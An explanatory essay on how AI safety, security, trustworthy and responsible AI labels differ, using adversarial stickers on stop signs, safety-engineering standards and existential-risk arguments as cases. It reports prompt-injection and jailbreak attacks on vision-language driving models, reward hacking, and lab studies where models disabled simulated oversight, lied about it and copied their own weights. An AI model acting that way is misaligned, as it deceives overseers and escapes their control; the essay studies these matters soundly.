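# Safety, security, trustworthy and responsible AI as labels for research groups

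## What a research group's label tells funders and peers

AI safety, AI security, trustworthy AI and responsible AI are labels that university groups, funding programmes and conferences use for the study of how artificial-intelligence systems fail and what to do about it. AI safety grew out of safety engineering and worries about very powerful AI, AI security out of computer security, trustworthy AI out of government policy, and responsible AI out of the ethics of organisations. The experiments overlap far more than these traditions do, and a group can often describe one piece of work under several labels.

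Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti or street art. An image classifier they had trained on American road signs misclassified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph, across 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. It classified every frame correctly when the sign had no stickers.

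Suppose a machine-learning group at a US university had this result and wanted funding and readers for the follow-up. If the group called the work AI safety in the engineer's sense, the project would be about keeping the car out of the junction, and stickers would be one of many things that can make it miss a stop sign, along with snow and glare. AI safety can also mean preventing very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The group would then have to argue that odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is an early, small case of a problem that gets worse as systems become more capable, which is a large claim to base on a sign classifier. If the group called the work AI security, the project would be about the person with the stickers or, for an agency that protects the state, about a hostile power and a military drone. Under trustworthy AI, resistance to stickers would be one item on a list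 with fairness, privacy and transparency. Under responsible AI, the group would study the manufacturer, including who tested the classifier, who approved it and who answers for a crash.

Eykholt and colleagues used the language of both safety and security. They chose road signs because the signs are important to transport safety, and they described a "security vulnerability". They thanked funders including the US National Science Foundation, a cybersecurity centre and a technology-policy lab.

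### Six terms that recur under every label

A model is robust if it keeps its performance when its inputs change, whether by chance or by attack. Robustness is always to a particular kind of change. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that shadows, natural light and printed patches can still fool sign-reading models, and that a defence against one of these attacks often makes a model more vulnerable to another.

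Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Eykholt and colleagues had to prevent one because their second classifier used a German dataset and they had no German stop signs to put stickers on. They replaced the German stop signs in the training data with pictures of American ones.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm without anyone intending it, such as a car nearing a junction when its software has missed the stop sign. A threat model states an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives a full threat model for attacks on cars and drones steered by vision-language models, which process both images and text. The attacker wants to push the vehicle off course. They know the model's standing instructions, and can send it test questions and place a printed sign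 in the camera's view. They cannot touch the vehicle, break into its software or see the model's internal workings. Under those limits, a sign reading "Proceed" failed while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in different colours made the driving model go.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A call for papers from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reprinted in Language Log's *Alignment*, describes aligned AI as systems whose goals and actions "are aligned with human values". A sign classifier that misreads a sign has made an error, but few people would call it misaligned because it has no real goals.

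A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single doctored image made vision-language models comply with a wide range of toxic requests. They also call their own attack a "cross-modal jailbreak", which is a looser use of the word because nobody trained the driving model to refuse to proceed. The attacker plants an instruction where the model will read it and process it as a legitimate one, which security researchers call prompt injection.

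### Who reads the label

Programme officers, the staff who run a grant programme, use a group's label to decide whether a proposal belongs with them and who should review it. For *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, NSF directs proposals on general reliability to other programmes if they involve no malicious or deceptive threat. A project on stickers placed on a road sign to deceive an AI system would qualify for SaTC, but one on snow covering the sign probably would not. NSF staff also use the applicant's keywords to find reviewers. The first keyword must come from a fixed list that has separate entries for "cyber-physical systems" and "data science, ML, and AI", and a road-sign project could honestly put either first.

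Conference reviewers work from headings set by the organisers. USENIX, a computing association, tells authors to include a threat model in security papers on machine learning, and excludes work that is mainly about robustness to noisy data. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, listed both robustness and safety under "trustworthy machine learning" for 2026. For 2027, ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, lists safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations", while AAAI runs a separate alignment track with its own review criteria. A USENIX reviewer of the road-sign paper would want to know who the attacker is, while a reviewer on the alignment track might reasonably ask how a misread stop sign relates to human values.

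Prospective students can use a group's label as a guide to training, jobs and sometimes funding. NSF has renamed its long-running cybersecurity scholarship program CyberAI and extended it to the security and resilience of AI systems. A student is more likely to find such a scholarship in a department that advertises AI security than in one that advertises responsible AI, even when the labs do much the same work.

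Companies and government agencies look for research groups whose work matches their own problems. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme of university-led research in interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The agencies present all three as matters of national security. They plan to combine academic talent with computing power and models on the scale of those at the leading AI companies, and they asked universities to describe their capabilities for a register of interested institutions. A group that describes its interpretability work only as trustworthy AI would need to explain how that work relates to national security.

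One project can carry several labels. Burbano and colleagues say in their introduction that researchers have neglected the "safety" of robots run by AI models, then index the paper under "Security". UC Santa Cruz announced the same work as a cybersecurity study in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). The paper's venue was the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, for which the engineering society IEEE invited papers on security, privacy, fairness and "secure and safe machine learning in practice".

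### Five questions to ask of a label

Funders and peers can learn little about a group from its label alone, because the labels overlap so much. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele note in *The terminology of AI regulation*, an article from a University of Toronto institute, that "AI safety" is not defined consistently in research and regulation. It is more useful to ask what a group means by its label, and five questions help to establish this.

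1. Which harms count? A crash counts under every label. A classifier that does worse on the worn signs of poorer districts is an obvious problem for trustworthy AI and barely one for security.
2. What causes the harm? It may be a fault or bad weather, an attacker, a goal that the model picked up in training, or a manufacturer that skipped a test.
3. Which methods does the group use? Security researchers build attacks. Safety engineers trace how a fault could turn into an accident, and people who study organisations read policies and interview staff.
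4. What evidence does the group owe? One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a hundred failed attacks do not prove that there is none.
5. Who is the audience? A regulator, a car maker and a machine-learning conference want different things from the same 84.8%.

Readers can go most badly wrong on the question about evidence, as later work on road signs shows. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published sticker attacks, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues, could stop four car models on sale in the United States from noticing a sign at all. The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

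Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to memory. Once one of these cars has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the camera at every look that could trigger the memory. In an invented example, if the camera gets 20 independent looks and the stickers have a 90% chance of working on each, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there, because one success is enough. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding and appearing attacks to account for memory, some that had looked 50% to 90% effective dropped to 6.6% or less.

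The 84.8% figure is therefore good evidence about a classifier but poor evidence about a car. A group that calls its work safety engineering should provide evidence about the car, because a classifier tested on its own cannot injure anyone. Some security researchers want this evidence too. Wang and colleagues, who published at a security symposium, wanted to know how the whole car behaves under attack. Trust may require something else. Coleman and colleagues connect safety with technical standards and measurable tests, and trust with relationships, which depend on who is trusting and what is at stake for them. An attack success rate doesn't measure these relationships.

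### How the official vocabulary moved

Governments also change which labels they favour. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (June 2025), Serena Oduro writes that over about a decade the official vocabulary moved from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and then "secure". Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a US research organisation concerned with technology's social effects, saw one of these changes firsthand.

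In November 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a public workshop to prepare for the new US AI Safety Institute. It proposed a working group called "Society and Technology" to deal with standards and with putting NIST's AI risk framework into practice. Oduro asked the organisers to take up civil-society concerns such as bias and discrimination in all the working groups, because those problems also arise in testing and in work on synthetic content. By her account, nobody acted on the request, and "Society and Technology" then became "Safety & Security".

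Governments then renamed the institutes themselves. In early 2025 the British government changed its AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute, with a focus on national security and crime, and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On June 3, 2025 the US Commerce Secretary announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it.

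Oduro argues for the side that lost, and her account of the working group is one participant's. The labels also overlapped more than her sequence suggests. The 2023 workshop had "Safe and Trustworthy" in its title, and a year later an international network of safety institutes was promising AI that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy", so for a while officials used the words together. A columnist in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noticed a similar drift from accountability, safety and responsibility to action, innovation and impact. The columnist called this an observation, not empirical analysis, and neither writer counted how often the words were used.

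The renamings are documented, though, and they affect some research groups more than others. The American centre is now working with NSF and DARPA on AI Forge, whose agenda includes understanding what models do and keeping them under human control. A group that called such work AI safety in 2023 can present it as national security research in 2026 with few changes to its experiments. This would be much harder for a group that studies bias, and the British institute has said that bias is not its focus.

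## Safety as safety engineering

Engineers who work on reactors, railways and aircraft had broadly agreed on what safety means long before the word was applied to AI. The definition in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), begins "freedom from unacceptable risk". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts this to "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and goes through the definition term by term. Ibrahim Habli is a safety engineer at the University of York.

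Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a rare fatal crash and a common scrape can carry the same risk. Fearnley and Habli (2025) note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that there is no universal threshold for acceptable risk, and that deciding which risks to accept rests on value judgements that vary between industries. Habli wants the people who would bear the risk, or a regulator acting for them, to take part in that decision.

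Safety engineering traditionally defines harm narrowly. Fearnley and Habli limit it to human health, property and the environment, and under health they count death, burns, broken bones and severe psychological injury such as trauma. The definition in the *IEC61508 Guide* is narrower, because it includes damage to property or the environment only if that damage then hurts people. An unfair loan decision falls outside both definitions, and so does a stolen password, unless someone gets hurt as a result. Habli also separates harm by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event.

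Habli's definition includes the word "use" because safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. The same sign classifier might be acceptable in a shuttle that drives slowly around a dry car park but unacceptable in a car on a foggy main road.

Two families of standards apply this meaning of safety in industry. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts it to road vehicles. It uses the phrase "unreasonable risk" and deals with hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. Companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties, so the definition also matters to lawyers and regulators.

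### From a hazard to a safety case

If a car has to stop at stop signs, engineers following ISO 26262 first describe that function, which ISO calls item definition, and then look for hazards. Habli gives the example of software that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. The engineers would also ask about snow, glare, a dirty lens and a lorry parked in front of the sign.

The next step is risk analysis, in which the engineers estimate how often each hazard will lead to harm and how bad the harm will be. In an invented example, the manufacturer and the regulator agree to accept one fatal crash from missed stop signs in every 100 million hours of driving. Only one missed sign in 100 leads to such a crash, because the junction is usually empty or the driver brakes in time. The car may therefore miss one sign in every million hours.

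IEC 61508 sets target failure rates in four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in continuous use, the SIL 1 target is between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. ISO 26262 has its own four levels, A to D, with D the strictest.

Finally, the engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific context. Fearnley and Habli trace the practice to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. For the stop-sign car, the engineers might claim that it stops reliably on mapped city streets in daylight, and support the claim with test records, an analysis of the brakes and a procedure for handing control to the driver in fog. A reviewer could object that the procedure works only if the driver is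 paying attention. Habli recommends safety cases for AI largely because they let reviewers challenge hidden assumptions like this one.

### How far testing can go

A function at SIL 4, the strictest level, must have a failure rate below 1 in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, assuming the failure rate is constant. If *r* is the maximum allowed rate per hour, software failing at exactly that rate has a probability of e^(−*rT*) of running for *T* hours without failing. The test must be long enough that such software would pass only 5% of the time, and solving e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/*r*.

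Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figure, and 460 million hours for 99% confidence. The table shows their figures for 95% confidence next to the SIL bands listed by PR electronics, an equipment maker. The last column converts the hours into years of continuous operation for one machine.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit | In years |
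|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of a system that met this target would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and with 10,000 copies on test the first failure would still take 114 years. They also considered whether developers could reach the target sooner by fixing bugs as they appeared. They extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and found that the last bug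 developers needed to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

A large fleet would accumulate the hours sooner. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would log 300 million hours in a little over eight years, and a million cars would do it in under one. But those cars would be carrying passengers while the evidence was being collected, and the hours count only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require that the developer detect every failure and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones, because a close match can still mislead. For example, some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Such a program could have no recorded failures and then fail repeatedly in a new installation where that combination sometimes occurs by chance. In one real assessment, a developer told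 assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

The IEC 61508 committee did not expect developers to run tests on this scale. Systematic failures come from design mistakes rather than worn-out parts, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard that contains the definitions, accepts that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may still claim to have reached the target if they have met all the standard's requirements. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard recommends methods for developing software but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's failure rate. They think this should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately.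 Because such demonstrations are so rare, a SIL 4 rating on software is, for now, mostly evidence about how people built it.

### Why learned components are harder

Good development practice depends on knowing what the software is supposed to do. Butler and Finelli wrote in 1993 that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But nobody can write a complete specification of what a stop sign looks like to a camera, so developers collect labelled pictures and train a model on them. Habli calls the gap between what people want from an AI system and what they specify "under-specificity". This gap leaves engineers and regulators without concrete requirements to test against. Habli also identifies a second problem, opacity: when engineers can't tell how a model reached its output, they struggle to trace a fault to its cause or predict when it will recur.

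A model's behaviour also changes with its context, in which Habli includes biases in the training data as well as outside details such as stickers on a sign. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition on inputs was already hard to meet for ordinary software, and it is nearly impossible for a camera on public roads, where new signs, weather and road layouts keep appearing. Retraining adds to the difficulty, because the hours a model logged before retraining are evidence only about the earlier version. The car standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions but not nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken, so it may not cover a classifier that misreads a sign in fog.

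General-purpose models such as chatbots are even harder to assess, because their developers often avoid committing to any particular use. A company that builds one into a product may have a clear use in mind but usually lacks access to the model and its training data, so it cannot accurately estimate the likelihood of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two kinds of work that have developed as a result. "Downstream" safety is the traditional assessment of a system in its context of use, including details such as road layout and weather. "Upstream" safety is the assessment of a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example of whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

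### What engineers have proposed

One response is to avoid relying on the learned component alone for safety. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is backwards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for engineers, includes the option to guard AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI.

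A backup makes the requirement easier to test. In the invented example, the car is allowed to miss one stop sign in a million hours. If a map of known stop signs catches 99 of every 100 signs the classifier misses, the classifier can miss one in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence, and a hundred test cars running day and night could drive them in under two weeks. About 300 catches in a row would support the figure for the map.

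But this works only if the map and the classifier fail independently. Roadworks could add a stop sign that isn't on the map and also partly hide it from the camera, causing both to fail at once. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program and concluded that no experiment could justify it at very low failure rates.

Another reply is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property instead of waiting for tests to reveal failures. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider testing alone intractable for self-driving cars and drones, and recommend proofs that rule out large classes of bad behaviour at the design stage. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, aim for strong, ideally provable assurance that an AI system meets mathematically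 specified requirements. Someone has to state those requirements first, which brings back the problem of specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the property people want, the specification, the running code and physical reality. A proof can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For example, engineers can prove that a car brakes whenever its software reports a stop sign without proving that the software reports every stop sign.

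The standards committees are also revising IEC 61508. The draft third edition, which BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment, divides AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies to class I without additions, and to class II only in combination with extra requirements from a companion specification. It does not list class III software as covered, although its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs such software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, so the 2010 edition, which does not include these classes, is still in force.

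Whether safety engineering methods will work well for AI is still unsettled. Coldicutt concludes in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety* that safe adoption of AI in engineered systems "is not a given" and will need new forms of assurance. This conclusion draws on a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research.

### Concept creep

While engineers have been trying to fit AI into their definition of safety, other people have been using the word more broadly. Fearnley and Habli describe this as "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way concepts related to harm expand over time. A concept can creep vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" to mean deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker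 ones. They later extended it vertically to acts that were unintended or happened only once, and horizontally to adults in workplaces and people online.

Fearnley and Habli take the engineering definition as their baseline because many researchers already see AI safety as an extension of safety science, the industrial standards use the definition, and people in the field largely agree on what it means.

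They then identify two horizontal expansions of safety. The first adds systemic injustice. Before it was renamed, the British AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, and a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included labour market disruption. The second adds existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The European Network for AI Safety, for instance, describes the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI.

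The vertical expansion concerns health. Engineers used to worry about physical trauma, but researchers now propose safety tests for offensive language and for a chatbot's effects on its users' emotional wellbeing. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause psychological harm, but it doesn't define the term. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the creep to the technology itself, because chatbots and social-media feeds can affect people's moods in many more ways than a reactor's control system could. They are also particularly concerned about vulnerable users, for whom effects that are minor for most people can be serious.

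One argument for defining AI safety broadly is that risk management becomes more complete when it covers many kinds of harm together, because analysts can see how the harms interact and where reducing one makes another worse. Another is that safety cases may become clearer. If "safe" can refer to crashes, discrimination or loneliness, developers have to state which harms they mean, how far they have reduced them and for whom.

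Defining AI safety broadly has caused disputes within the field. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace-safety agency also taking charge of discrimination and layoffs. Both worried that the field would take on too much and that its central term would become vague. Researchers are also split over existential risk, because some who want to build safe systems do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements that have promoted the subject. Blurred boundaries with ethics and governance make it harder to say who is responsible for what, and easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

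Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. They cite well-chosen quotations rather than counting how people use the word, so their evidence shows that the wider meanings exist but not how common they are. Their result also depends on which definition they start from. Existential risk is a late addition to the engineering definition, but a researcher who entered the field because of superintelligent machines could see the engineering concerns as the later addition. The expansion can also reverse, as it did when the British institute dropped bias from its focus.

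Not all safety engineers want to keep the old boundary. Habli thinks AI safety should consider harms from social bias to physical accidents, as long as it keeps the specialist methods developed for safety-critical industries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering.

### What the label tells other engineers

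Researchers in control theory, robotics and formal verification usually associate "safety" with a physical system, a precise statement of what must never happen and a guarantee that it won't. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme used the word similarly. A reviewer from one of these fields would probably ask which states count as unsafe and what the guarantee assumes about the world, neither of which can be determined from a high average benchmark score.

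The Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of this tradition. An earlier brochure for the center lists four professors. Two of them, Clark Barrett and David Dill, worked on formal verification, and a third, Mykel Kochenderfer, came from aeronautics. The mission was to develop "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and to establish confidence in how they behave. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Kochenderfer says the lab and the center want quantitative tools for validating systems, and that a significant gap remains in doing this efficiently.

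One of the centre's flagship projects, described in Stanford University's *Research*, shows what such a guarantee involves. The researchers train a neural network to control a vehicle. They also train a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state the vehicle could be in. Safe starting states fall on one side of a threshold and dangerous states on the other. If the researchers can prove that the controller never lets the number cross the threshold, the vehicle cannot get from a safe start to a dangerous state. They use Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to search for counterexamples, and feed any it finds back into training.

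The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), written for prospective industry partners, still places the centre in the School of Engineering and explains its purpose in terms of AI components in safety-critical systems. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who works on navigation, are the co-directors. Students can take a course on validating safety-critical systems, and sponsors include Ford, Siemens and Torc Robotics. But the faculty has grown well beyond the original team and now includes a psychiatrist who helped create mental-health safety benchmarks for language models, computer scientists who study fairness, and a professor of medicine who co-directs the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Together, the staff represent all of Fearnley and Habli's expansions. A student who applied because of the centre's name could therefore end up either proving theorems about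 aircraft or testing how chatbots affect depressed users.

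## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

For researchers worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, AI safety is mainly about preventing catastrophe, up to human extinction. If only enormous harms count, work on today's systems needs a further justification, such as the one Critch and Krueger (2020) give in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that solutions to everyday safety problems could help later if they still worked on much more capable systems. Solutions that stopped working could do harm by giving developers false confidence. Critch and Krueger also say that fairness and transparency, which few people now call safety problems, could become matters of survival if AI gains much more influence over the world.

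### From capable agents to irreversible harm

The usual argument has four steps, each of which has critics. First, developers will build AI agents, systems that act on their own to achieve goals, and some will be capable enough to get around human control. Second, some of those agents will have goals that nobody intended. Third, they will resist correction, and people will lose control of them. Fourth, the resulting harm could be irreversible.

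Many AI researchers doubt that the technology is heading towards such agents. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. One respondent wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own.

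The reply is that companies are deliberately building agents because they are useful, and that an agent could be dangerous without being good at everything. Critch and Krueger think AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list more specific abilities that would matter in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people and evading oversight. Their evidence ends in December 2025, when they judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. But the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the objection is weaker than it was a year ago.

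Goals can go wrong in two main ways. Developers may reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. An agent may also learn the wrong goal from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

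Mistakes like these may become harder to see as AI systems improve. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, and developers could then fix the scoring as they would an ordinary bug. But in one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Models have also become better at recognising when they are in a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. None of this proves that a model will develop a dangerous long-term goal, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's misbehaviour foreshadows anything worse.

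In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people will always be able to switch off a system that has a bad goal. Safety researchers mostly disagreed strongly, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. The safety researchers usually reason from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. An agent whose goal is to win a boat race can't win once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody told it to value its own survival.

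Some laboratory evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers. These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do, because telling a model to achieve a goal "at all costs" strongly encourages such behavior.

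Whether an off switch works also depends on what people have connected the system to. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, but an agent with access to cloud computing has more. Sceptics can take comfort that people decide how much access to grant. Bengio and colleagues are less reassured because competition gives companies reasons to grant more access and spend less on safeguards.

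Hendrycks and colleagues quote a saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood", because regulators usually tighten the rules after a crash. Nobody could tighten the rules after human extinction, so people who take the risk seriously want precautions before there is conclusive evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

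42% of Field's respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. One answer is to multiply likelihood by severity, as safety engineers do. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of research. If the chance is 0.001%, the figure is 80,000. Engineers can count how often a car misses a stop sign, but they have no record of extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate the probability of one.

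Modest disagreements about each step can also compound into a very large disagreement about the overall risk. If a researcher gives each of the four steps a 90% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 50% for each step it is about 6%, and with 10% it is 0.01%. This may help explain why, as Field reports, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it below 1%. The calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as someone deliberately using AI to cause one.

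### How "safety" became the word

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing, worried that AI could cause a catastrophe before this concern was called "safety". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the modern version of the worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2008 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). While preparing the book, Bostrom surveyed leading AI researchers with Vincent Müller. They reprint their invitation in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The invitation is about the future and impacts of AI and doesn't use the word "safety".

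Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, presented the subject to machine-learning researchers as a matter of accidents. They defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from the poor design of an AI system, and noted that people often called the prevention of such accidents "AI safety". They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

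- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for a tidy office by disabling its own vision, so that it finds no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to decide what to throw away without asking a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
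- **Distribution shift:** it uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could study accidents productively without discussing superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They listed the people who worried about superintelligence separately, as the "futurist community". But they expected their five problems to become more important as AI became more capable, and hoped that work on them would help with both short-term and long-term risks. They treated attacks on AI systems and malicious use of AI as related topics outside their main subject.

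Later writers could therefore use the paper for different purposes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark but defines AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of AGI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real systems and looks for aspects of those systems' failures that the original categories miss.

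In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues defined "ML safety" more broadly, as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events, such as a car meeting a stop sign printed on someone's shirt. The definition has no minimum size of harm, and it covers four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, including values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

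*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this scope is wider than that of the 2016 paper. For example, Amodei and colleagues would have put the stickers on the stop sign under security, a neighbouring topic, while Hendrycks and colleagues include them in safety.

David Krueger, a former research director at the British AI Safety Institute and co-author of the 2020 paper on existential safety, describes these changes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He thinks people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their concerns more legitimate, by broadening the term to include problems like self-driving cars crashing. He says this partly worked, but the broader meaning then became inconvenient. At the British institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.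 Krueger says people had popularised "existential safety" to counter this dilution of "AI safety".

Around the time "AI safety" caught on, others began to use "AI alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity. The terms' connotations have since shifted. A researcher recently told Krueger that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

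This is one participant's view of other people's motives, but some documents are consistent with it. In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested that researchers found it easier to explain their work through smaller, more concrete problems, and that some academics were put off by the subject's association with science fiction. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, wrote that its 2016 grant for a centre at Berkeley could help with "establishing AI safety research as a field".

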